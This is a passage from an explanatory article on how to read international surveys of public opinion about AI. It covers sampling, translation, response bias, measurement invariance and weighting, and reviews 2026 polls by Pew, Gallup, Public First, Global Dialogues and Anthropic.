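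Many international surveys about AI use online quota panels instead. A *quota sample* matches the population on traits such as age and sex, but its members aren't chosen at random. People sign up to answer surveys for money or points, and a survey company invites them until it has enough people in each group. This is cheap and fast, but it misses people who are offline or wouldn't join a panel.

A company can also survey users of its own product, as in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which covers users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries. Such a survey misses everyone who avoids the product, including many of the people who most object to AI.

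Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test of how much random selection matters. In summer 2021, Pew surveyed 29,937 US adults through three randomly recruited online panels and three opt-in samples, whose members had volunteered. It compared their answers with government records and large official surveys. According to Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

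The opt-in samples were accurate on how people had voted in 2020, but they overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. A panel can therefore match past votes and still contain the wrong mix of people for questions about a future without paid work. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reports that answers from some subgroups in opt-in surveys stayed highly biased even after weighting to known population totals.

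Pew's figures are for the United States, where most people are online. The problem can be much worse elsewhere. If a share $c$ of a country's people are online, an online survey of them has an error of

$$(1-c)\,(p_{\text{online}}-p_{\text{offline}})$$

where $p$ is the share in each group who want a given future. Suppose 60% of people are online, and 70% of them want advanced AI, against 40% of those offline. The true figure is 58%, but the survey shows 70%, whether it has a thousand respondents or a million. Giving more weight to older respondents helps only if older people who are online want the same things as older people who aren't.

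Comparisons are even riskier when the type of sample differs between countries. For a survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos (2026) used a randomly recruited panel in the United States and its ordinary online polls in other countries. A gap between Americans and everyone else could come partly from that difference. The spring 2025 survey used in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* mixed telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. This allowed it to include people who are offline, but people may give more polite answers to an interviewer than to an online questionnaire.

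Some online respondents may not be people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, and outside researchers can't test the detection tool. The participants had good records from earlier surveys, so other samples may contain more nonhuman responses. When the researchers had chatbots take the survey, the chatbots scored better than humans on nearly every quality measure, so an ordinary attention check probably wouldn't catch them.

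### Translation and the Google-Ipsos survey

Cantril's team checked translations by translating them back into English. This catches mistakes but can miss a word that is correct yet misleading. For example, "control" becomes *contrôle* in French and comes back as "control", so the check finds no problem. But *contrôle* often means an inspection, and a French respondent who wants more *contrôle* of AI may be thinking of inspections by officials.

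A team is more likely than a single translator to notice when a translation changes a question's meaning. Two translators work separately, a third person compares their versions and settles the differences, and someone who took no part in the translation checks the result. A few people in each country then explain in their own words what they think each question means.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a carefully translated survey. Google and Ipsos questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. They wrote the questions in English, and cApStAn, an agency that specialises in survey translation, helped them remove terms that would translate badly. Together they wrote guidelines for every question in every language, which set the translation of key terms and answer scales. Ipsos's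 local teams and outside firms then translated the questionnaire, and the researchers reviewed and revised it before the survey began. Coders sorted most open answers in the original language.

The survey was available only in English in Nigeria and only in English and Hindi in India, which excluded people who couldn't read those languages. Respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age and gender. In India, 70% of respondents were men and the average age was 30. Kelley and colleagues warn that their samples don't represent the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

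They asked people who had heard of AI what its long-term effect on society would be:

| Country | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Either, depending on what happens | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 51% | 8% | 26% | 2% |
| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 41% | 4% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 60% | 2% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 40% | 8% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 39% | 8% |
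| Australia | 18% | 14% | 43% | 9% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 42% | 11% |

The remaining respondents expected roughly equal amounts of good and bad, or little effect. These are expectations, so the table doesn't show what respondents wanted. It also can't show how much of India's lead reflects Indian opinion and how much comes from having young, mostly male panel members. Kelley and colleagues add that Indian panels are known in the industry for *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

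### Why the same answer can mean different things

Careful translation is not enough when respondents don't know the concept being translated. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that wording which is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. "Superintelligence", for example, is hard to translate clearly. In Chinese, the usual word for the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" is also the "smart" in "smartphone", so some readers may think the term means a very good phone. It is safer to leave the term out and describe what the systems can do, as in the rewritten scenario earlier.

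People also differ in how readily they agree. Suppose exactly half the people in each of two countries want AI development to slow down. In country A, 10% of people agree with any statement they see, and in country B 30% do. If the rest answer honestly, the share who agree that development should slow down is

$$\text{A: } 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.5 = 55\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.3 + 0.7\times 0.5 = 65\%$$

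The 10-point gap is entirely due to a habit of agreeing. Researchers can detect this habit by giving a random half of each sample the opposite statement, that development should *not* slow down. In B, 65% would also agree with that statement, leaving 35% who disagree. Averaging the 65% who agree with the original statement and the 35% who disagree with its opposite gives the correct figure of 50%.

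Some people tend to choose the ends of a rating scale and others the middle. If mild supporters choose 9 out of 10 in one country and 6 in another, the averages will differ even though the opinions don't. The share of people above the midpoint would be the same, so it helps to publish that as well. Questions that make people choose between options, as in a conjoint experiment, avoid the problem.

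The share of people who answer "don't know" also varies between countries. In the Google-Ipsos survey it ranged from 2% to 11%. A pollster who drops these answers assumes that the people who gave them would have split like everyone else. Some of them may never have heard of AI, while others may have an opinion they don't want to share.

People have good reason to keep quiet where criticising government policy can get them into trouble. If a government has made leadership in AI a national goal, saying "I would like AI development to stop" criticises its policy. Anonymous online questionnaires help only if people believe they are anonymous. A *list experiment* doesn't require anyone to reveal their view. Half the sample sees three harmless statements and says how many they agree with, but not which. The other half does the same with those three plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5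 and 1.8, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. But with 500 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be around 11 percentage points.

Caution might also partly explain why Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred regulation by government authorities. The conjoint format gave them some protection, since anyone who rejected a government proposal could have been objecting to its other features. The results don't show how much respondents needed that protection.

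### Measurement invariance

Researchers can test for some of these problems if they ask several questions about the same thing. Suppose a survey measures how much people want AI development to slow down with three statements, which respondents rate from 0 to 10:

- I would like advanced AI to arrive later rather than sooner.
- I would like companies to spend longer testing new AI systems.
- I would like the government to limit the size of new AI systems.

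A standard model treats each rating $x$ as the result of an underlying wish $\eta$ that nobody can observe directly:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the rating rises with the wish, $\tau$ is the rating's starting point, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. *Measurement invariance* means that the statements work in the same way in every country. Researchers test it in three steps:

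1. *Configural invariance.* The same statements belong together in each country. If people in one country see testing as unrelated to speed, the comparison stops here.
2. *Metric invariance.* The $\lambda$ of each statement is the same everywhere. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether older people want a slowdown more than younger people do.
3. *Scalar invariance.* The $\tau$ of each statement is also the same, so two people with the same wish give the same rating on average, wherever they live. Only then can researchers safely compare national averages.

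The statement about government is likely to fail the third step. People in a country where trust in the state is high might rate that statement 3 points higher than equally cautious people elsewhere. The country's average score across three statements would then be 1 point higher, even though its people don't want a slowdown more than people elsewhere do.

To run the test, researchers fit the model to all countries at once, force the values of $\lambda$ to be equal across countries, then the values of $\tau$, and check how much worse the model fits each time. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports this test for English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire. One measure of fit, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.974 to 0.971 and then to 0.964. Many researchers accept a drop of up to 0.01 at each step, so the translation passed.

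Measurement invariance is harder to establish across more countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. When the researchers treated all six as measures of a single attitude, metric invariance held but scalar invariance didn't. Scalar invariance held only when they separated lethal uses from non-lethal ones. They therefore used the single score to study what predicts support, but compared countries on lethal and non-lethal uses separately.

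The test needs several questions, so it can't check a survey with only one question about a scenario. It also can't detect a habit that shifts every answer equally. If people in one country rate all three statements 2 points too high, the model overestimates how much they want a slowdown.

### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can catch some of these shifts by asking everyone to rate the same invented example, called an *anchoring vignette*. A survey might ask how much control over AI people would like humans to have, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and then ask them to rate this hospital on the same scale:

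> AI systems decide how to treat patients. Doctors can overrule the systems, but have to give a written reason each time.

Two people might answer like this:

| | Control they would like | Control in the hospital | Compared with the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in country A | 7 | 7 | Wants the same amount |
| Person in country B | 7 | 4 | Wants more |

Both people gave the same answer about what they want, but they use the scale differently. To the person in A, a 7 means the power to overrule with some paperwork, while to the person in B it means something stricter. Researchers can then compare the share of people in each country who want more control than the hospital has, instead of comparing raw averages.

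The hospital vignette works only if people rate it by the same standard as their own wishes, and if everyone pictures roughly the same hospital. Someone used to overworked doctors may assume the hospital's doctors never have time to overrule anything, and so give it a lower rating. Vignettes also take interview time, so it makes sense to save them for the two or three most important questions.

### What survives when invariance fails

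If metric invariance holds, researchers can still compare relationships found within each country. They can also compare experimental effects, such as how much adding a drawback to a scenario reduces support for it, because a constant habit in how people answer affects both versions equally and cancels out. For the same reason, changes over time within one country are safer to interpret than differences between countries, provided the questions and sampling stay the same.

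A rough ranking of countries may also be reliable when scalar invariance fails. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The original questionnaire measured four aspects of trust in scientists, and scalar invariance failed. Yang and Ma used alignment, a method that searches for the national averages that require the fewest large differences in how the questions work across countries. It succeeded for only two of the four aspects. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.971 with the old one, but 62 of the 68 places changed position, typically by 3 ranks and in one case by 15.

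Most of that movement came from dropping two aspects, because the ranking barely changed when Yang and Ma aligned the remaining two. To interpret a country's rank, readers therefore need to know which questions went into the score as well as how people understood them. In the original study, people with populist attitudes towards science also trusted scientists less, but the aligned scores showed no significant link.

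*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) assumes invariance, though it says this is "not exactly true". It advises readers to treat its country scores on social liberalism as a ranking, not a measurement, even for the countries at the top and bottom. Researchers disagree on how strict to be. According to Yang and Ma, some consider the lack of invariance an overstated problem, while others think it can distort averages, rankings and relationships in ways that look like real differences. The stricter view seems wiser for a question about superintelligence, which most people have had little reason to think about.

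### The World Values Survey analysis

The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, asks in its eighth wave whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya, Peru, Japan and the United States. Their preprint, dated October 2026, has not been peer reviewed.

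The question mixes what people expect with what they want, as does "Will AI mostly help or harm people?" Flanders and Nungsari call the answers favourable or unfavourable evaluations rather than "support" or "opposition" because people were asked about AI's value to society, not about whether they would use AI or support a policy on it.

Researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict people's view of AI from their other survey answers. Given one person with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable view, the model gave the person with the favourable view a higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictor by far was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. When the researchers fitted a separate model for each country, this question was among the ten best predictors in at least some runs for all 24 countries.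 Openness to letting experts make decisions, university education, using email and favourable views of immigration also predicted a favourable view of AI, though less consistently. These associations don't show what causes people's views.

The patterns didn't always hold in new countries. When Flanders and Nungsari trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, its success rate fell to about 65% on average, and it did little better than guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

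The researchers also sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and circumstances, without using their answers to the question about AI. The share of people with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49% in a group of religious social traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists, though several religious groups were almost as favourable as the secular individualists. Group membership explained only 0.7% of the variation in people's views. The researchers conclude that national averages are a poor guide to how people will receive AI, because each country contains several of these groups and people within each group disagree. An appeal to scientific progress might persuade one group and have little effect on another.

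The advice is sound, but the 0.7% supports it less strongly than it appears to. The figure describes groups that include people from different countries, and on a yes-or-no question, groups can differ a lot while explaining only a small percentage of the variation. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in an equally large one had favourable views, nationality would explain only 4% of the variation, even though the two countries would have opposite majorities.

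The bigger problem is that these averages leave out everyone who didn't answer "good" or "bad". Among those who did, 57% said "good". But 12% of all respondents said they had never heard of AI, and others didn't know or didn't answer. When these people are included, the share who said "good" falls to 47%.

Leaving these people out can even change which countries look most favourable. Flanders and Nungsari divide the 24 countries into three sets:

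| Countries | Favourable, among those who said "good" or "bad" | Roughly, if people who had never heard of AI also count |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (4, including Egypt and Indonesia) | 66% | 54% |
| Mixed (10, including Kenya and Peru) | 57% | 50% |
| Secular (10, including Japan and Sweden) | 61% | 57% |

The last column is the product of each set's averages, so it is only approximate. The religious-traditional countries rank first by one method and second by the other. The surveys in Morocco and Singapore recorded no respondents who had never heard of AI, which may reflect how interviewers there asked the question. Flanders and Nungsari point out that nobody has tested whether the questions mean the same thing across languages.

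### How weighting changes "world opinion"

Even with perfect national figures, there are several ways to combine them. Suppose a survey asks about a pause in AI development in three countries:

| Country | Population | Support a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,400 million | 30% |
| Medium | 70 million | 60% |
| Small | 10 million | 60% |

If each country counts equally, average support is $(30+60+60)/3 = 50\%$. If each person counts equally, it is

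$$\frac{1400\times 30 + 70\times 60 + 10\times 60}{1480} \approx 32\%$$

Support for a pause is 60% in the median country. A newspaper could therefore use the same data to report that the world is evenly split, that less than a third of people want a pause, or that a clear majority does.

The population-weighted average estimates the share of people in these countries who want a pause, which is what most readers think "world opinion" means. The equal-country average describes a typical country, which may matter more for a treaty that each government has to sign. The population-weighted average depends almost entirely on one survey, because the large country has 95% of the people. If that country's online panel is off by 10 points, the error shifts the average by about 9.5 points.

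Publishers combine results from different countries in different ways. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) gives averages across 32 countries, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports medians from a Pew survey of 25. Flanders and Nungsari weight their 24 samples equally in their prediction models but not in their overall figure of 57%. None of these sets of countries is a random sample of the world's countries, and adding or dropping a few can change the result. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys over the years, so anyone looking for a trend should compare only the countries included every time.

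### A checklist for published surveys

- Read the exact question. Decide whether it asks what people expect, want or feel, or which policy they support, and ignore the headline until then.
- Find out how people got into the sample in each country, and whether the method changed between countries.
- Look for who couldn't take part, such as people offline or people who don't read the survey's languages.
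- Check the number of respondents per country. A total of 10,000 may mean only 1,000 in each.
- See who translated the questions, who checked the translations, and whether the survey explained terms such as "superintelligence".
- Look up how many people said "don't know" or had never heard of AI, and recalculate the percentages with them included.
- If the report compares averages on a scale made from several questions, look for a test of scalar invariance. If it compares answers to one question, treat small gaps between countries as unproven.
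- Consider whether honest answers could be risky in any of the countries.
- For any "global" figure, find the list of countries and the weights, and work out the result with a different weighting.
- Note who paid for the survey and whether they published the full questionnaire and data.

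## What multi-country surveys have found

An ideal survey of what people want from advanced AI would ask separately about the futures they expect and the futures they want, describe whole trajectories, and use representative samples in several countries. No published survey appears to do all three.

In the 1960s, Galtung and his colleagues asked people in several countries what they expected and what they hoped for, but their questions covered science and society in general. Recent studies of AI are all limited in scope too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between regulations rather than between possible futures. Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed a random sample, but only in Sweden, and asked only what people expected to happen.

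A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared expectations with preferences, but only in the United States. Half of Americans expected that developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, while nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. These shares add up to at least 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have expected minimal safeguards while supporting heavy regulation.

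Two other studies are less relevant than their titles suggest. They cover the qualities people want in AI systems, and someone can want chatbots to be honest and polite without wanting anyone to build superintelligence. Despite the word "expect" in its title, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) measures which features 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States want AI systems to have. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers of about 40 words each from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who imagined telling a language model how to behave.

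### What each survey measures

The largest surveys of 2026 have better samples than most of these studies, but few include questions about what people want from AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents a survey that Gallup conducted with Microsoft, also in 37 countries. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a June survey of 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. In September, Public First polled six countries for the news organisation Politico, and the Ukrainian-language outlet IRTAFAX (2026) reported the results.

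Two projects come closer to measuring what futures people want. One is Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. The other is Anthropic's set of interviews with users of its chatbot.

| What it measures | Survey and sample | Question, in substance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
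| Forecast | Pew Research Center: 42,151 adults in 36 countries, February–May 2026, plus 3,488 in the US in June | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in your country over the next 20 years? | Median of 46% fewer, 9% more, 25% not sure |
| Forecast | Public First: over 18,000 people in 15 countries, June 2026 | Will AI make society better or worse? | Most negative in the US and Canada, most positive in Nigeria |
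| Forecast mixed with judgement | Gallup: at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, published September 2026 | Will AI mostly help or harm people in your country? | "Help": 36% in the US, 93% in China |
| Feeling | Pew Research Center: 37 countries | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | Median of 37% more concerned, 41% equally concerned and excited |
| Feeling | Gallup: 37 countries | Which emotions do you feel about AI? | Average of 72% with positive feelings, 41% with negative ones |
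| Policy preference | Politico and Public First: over 2,000 people in each of six countries, 13–15 September 2026 | Should development of more powerful AI pause or continue? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| Desired future | Global Dialogues: people in dozens of countries | Would you prefer a society that guarantees jobs or one that guarantees an income? | 52% jobs, 39% income |
| Desired future | Anthropic: 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | What do you want from AI? | Open answers |

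Public First's question is also partly a judgement, because respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as a better society. Pew's question about jobs is the purest forecast in the table. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), respondents could also answer that AI "will not make much difference" or that they weren't sure. None of these answers shows whether they would mind having less work to do.

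### Why Pew and Gallup had opposite headlines

Pew and Gallup published their results within a week of each other. Pew's headline was that more people expect AI to cause job loss than growth, and Gallup's was that optimism about AI is widespread. The findings are compatible because someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs may still expect it to help people overall, for example by improving medicine.

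Gallup and Pew also asked about feelings differently. Gallup found that positive emotions outweighed negative ones in 34 of its 37 countries. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that, on average, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. These figures add up to 113%, so on average at least 13% of people must have reported both kinds of feelings. Pew had people choose between being more concerned, more excited or equally both. Someone who is curious and worried counts on both sides in Gallup's results, but probably belongs in Pew's "equally both" group.

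Gallup's choice to count curiosity as positive also matters, because people can be curious about something without wanting it. The Ipsos AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026, asks separately whether products that use AI make people excited and whether they make people nervous, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Pew's or Gallup's.

The two surveys also covered different countries. Pew's 37 countries didn't include China or Vietnam, where people gave Gallup some of the most positive answers. People there may have reasons to avoid criticising a technology their government promotes.

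Finally, Gallup asked only people who knew that AI exists about its future impact, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In Malawi, that was 12% of adults. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Malawians, only about 120 answered these questions, which gives a margin of error of around 9 percentage points. More importantly, their answers can't show what the other 88% would think of AI if they knew about it.

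Pew's figures include people who know little about AI, and many of them chose "not sure". Singh, in *India less worried about AI job losses than richer nations, data shows*, reports that 39% of Indians had heard or read nothing about AI. When asked about AI's effect on jobs, 35% of Indians weren't sure, 29% expected fewer jobs, 21% expected more and 12% expected little difference. A headline citing only the 29% would be accurate but would leave out the largest group.

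### Gloomy forecasts without gloomy feelings

Pew asked the same people about jobs and about their feelings, and the answers didn't always match. South Koreans had one of the gloomiest forecasts for jobs. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* gives the share who expected fewer jobs as 76%, level with Australia and ahead of the United States at 71%. Yet only 18% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, while 61% were equally concerned and excited and 21% were more excited. (Pew names Israel as the only country with more excited people than concerned ones, presumably because South Korea's 3-point difference is too small to be statistically significant.)

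Pew's data can't explain this. South Koreans may think AI's benefits would make up for the lost jobs. They may also see less harm in losing jobs because the population is ageing and employers will have fewer workers to hire. Asking people what future they want would help separate these explanations.

In about half of the countries, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses, but in many countries they also felt more positive about AI. In Germany, 26% of those who had heard a lot were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing.

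Some of the difference on jobs arises because people who know less about AI are more often unsure. Even so, if a government taught people about AI to make them more optimistic, they might become less worried about the technology but more convinced that it would take their jobs. Their views might also not change, because people who already like AI may choose to read more about it.

Which age group appears more pessimistic about AI can depend on the question. In Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to expect job losses. But in 15 of the 37 countries, the older group was more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Older people may worry about things other than jobs, or may be less familiar with AI.

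The share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. They are now as likely to be concerned as Americans aged 50 and over.

### The worried West

Although their questions differed, the surveys all found that people in rich Western countries are unusually worried about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these countries use AI every day. The seven rich Western countries in Gallup's survey dominated its ranking of the most concerned, with the United States first. In Public First's survey, the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive views, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

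Pew compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income countries in *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026):

| Median share of adults who… | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| expect fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| aren't sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
| expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| are more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
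| are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |

Richer and poorer countries differ about twice as much in their forecasts about jobs as in their concern. People in poorer countries are more often unsure, or equally concerned and excited, but they aren't noticeably more excited.

*Wealth* is the explanation with the most data behind it. Across Pew's countries, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of people expecting fewer jobs is 0.60, so differences in wealth can account for about 36% of the variation between countries. But being rich doesn't seem to be enough to make a country anxious about AI. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the survey, and only 46% of its people expected fewer jobs. South Korea and Israel are also rich without being especially worried.

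The gap could also result from *uncertainty*, because people in poorer countries more often answered "not sure" and so couldn't count as expecting job losses. A rough calculation suggests that this is a small part of it. Without the unsure people, the shares expecting fewer jobs would be about $55/78 = 71\%$ in high-income countries and $36/66 = 55\%$ in middle-income ones. The gap shrinks only from 19 points to 16. (These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different countries.)

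AI use doesn't explain the pattern well either. People in Singapore, China and Israel are more likely than Americans to use AI daily and are much more positive. People in Vietnam are also very positive, although only 12% use AI daily, compared with 23% of Americans.

Within countries, the heaviest users were almost always the least anxious. Among Americans, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. If using AI simply reassured people, less frequent users should be less worried than people who have never tried it. Perhaps some people try AI, dislike what they see and use it less. Gallup would have to interview the same people repeatedly to find out.

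The pattern may also have more to do with the English-speaking world than with the West. Gallup's seven countries are the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. English is an official or main language in all but the Netherlands. People in these countries may share news stories and political arguments about AI that people in Italy or Poland rarely see.

*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey by Mandate in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Left-wing hostility to AI was also found mainly in the United States and Britain.

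Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or answered "don't know" about AI's merits, so continental Europeans may be more undecided than positive. Public First also found the French more negative than the British, but it asked about the future, while Mandate asked about harm that people think AI is already doing.

Concern about AI in Europe may also be catching up with levels elsewhere. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited rose by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands and 6 in Hungary. Gallup plans to publish results from 140 countries in January 2027. Data from more European countries would make it easier to tell whether language matters.

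Other explanations are plausible but untested. Husan Chahal, a researcher whom Cave quotes, points out that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. Zhang and Johnson connect pessimism in rich countries with fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and optimism elsewhere with hopes of growth. Researchers could test the second explanation by checking whether people who expect to lose office jobs view AI more negatively, and whether views still differ between countries among people with similar jobs.

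The answer may also depend on whose future people have in mind. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell told Cave that people in the West, where worry about AI is common, tend to think AI might be good for them as individuals but is less likely to be good for their country. In Singapore, which is generally optimistic, 83% of people who knew about AI thought it would improve their own daily life and 77% thought it would help people in their country. A survey of desired futures should therefore specify whether respondents are choosing for themselves or for everyone, since someone might happily accept a machine that does her job but vote against a world in which machines do everyone's.

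### Who wants a pause

The Politico poll is the clearest recent evidence on policy preferences in several countries. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. According to IRTAFAX, people chose between pausing further development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing work on more powerful models because they could greatly benefit humanity.

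Between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue. The pause led by more than 5 points in all six countries. The margin of error on such a lead is about 4 points, so more people preferred a pause in every country. But the poll doesn't establish a majority for it in any of them, because even the highest share, 50.8%, has a margin of error of 2.2 points.

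Many people were undecided. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Among those who took a side, about 61% wanted a pause.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with other American polls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want developers to spend longer on testing without wanting them to stop, so support for a pause should be lower. Pollsters who make it easy to answer "don't know" will also tend to record less support for every other answer.

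The options in the Politico poll combined policies with reasons. Someone who wanted development to continue so that their country would stay ahead of China, but doubted that it would help humanity much, had no option that matched their view. As with other policy preferences, an answer about a pause doesn't reveal which future someone wants.

The poll took place just after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, while warnings about AI were in the headlines. Some of the support for a pause may have been a response to that week's news. Measuring how much would require asking the same question again in a quieter month.

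The poll also asked about the risk that AI destroys humanity. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents called the risk at least moderate. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share of Americans who see a real danger of extinction is therefore 63% or 37%, depending on whether "moderate" counts. One respondent might use that word for a 1% chance and another for a 40% chance. Asking for a probability would avoid this ambiguity, but many people find such questions hard to answer.

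Attitudes to a pause may also depend on what people think other countries will do. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in the technological race if this guaranteed safety. Because the question includes a trade-off, it is more informative than asking whether people value safety. But no government can guarantee safety by falling behind while other countries carry on, so people who accept this trade-off do not necessarily support their country pausing alone.

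Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. On a separate question, almost half said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. The voters who wanted a pause and those who didn't want to fall behind add up to less than 100%, so they could be entirely different people. A voter could also hold both views without contradiction, by supporting a pause that China joins and rejecting one that it doesn't. Pollsters could test this by asking about both kinds of pause.

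### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

One question in Global Dialogues comes much closer to measuring what future people want. Participants chose between a society that guarantees everyone a job (52%) and one that guarantees everyone an income (39%). The remaining 9% chose neither.

People can answer this question without forecasting anything, and they can't ask for both. Their answer would also matter enormously if AI could do most work. Governments could let AI take over jobs and pay everyone from the proceeds if people mainly wanted money, but even a generous payment won't satisfy people who want work for its own sake.

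The 52% figure doesn't show which of these is true. People may choose guaranteed jobs because they enjoy working, because they think others should work for their money, or because they doubt that a government would keep paying people it no longer needs. The last reason is a prediction about what governments would do, so the question should ask people to assume that the payments are secure. It should also specify how much the payments would buy, because some people might prefer a guaranteed job to a small payment but not to one worth more than today's average wage.

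Survey questions also need to describe the jobs. A guaranteed job as a nurse is very different from one checking forms that an AI system has already checked. If people picture jobs like nursing, the result may overstate how many would choose the society that a government could actually provide.

Each round of Global Dialogues involves roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Participants volunteer to take online surveys, so they are not a random sample. If they were, the 13-point lead for jobs would have a margin of error of about 6 points and would be too large to put down to chance. Most countries also contribute too few people to compare, so the result can't show, for example, that Kenyans want guaranteed jobs more than Germans do.

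Pew found that a median of 46% of people expect fewer jobs, but this figure and the 52% come from different people in different countries. Together, they don't show that about half the world fears losing what it wants. Those who expect AI to eliminate jobs may be the ones who would prefer an income, or the ones who most want jobs protected.

The choice also covers only one feature of a future, leaving out how quickly AI changes work, who controls the systems and whether people want AI to be able to replace them.

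### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed by a version of Claude about what they want from AI. In all, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part.

People could describe their wishes in their own words, as they did for Cantril's interviewers. Unlike a questionnaire, an AI interviewer can also follow up on a vague answer, and it can hold far more conversations than human interviewers could. If someone says she wants AI to save her time, the interviewer can ask what she would do with that time. She may say she wants to see more of her children, which is a much better guide to the life she would choose than her first answer.

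But everyone in the sample uses Claude, and most people in the world don't use AI. Across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, the median share of people who had never tried it was 57%. In Malawi, only 3% of people had tried it.

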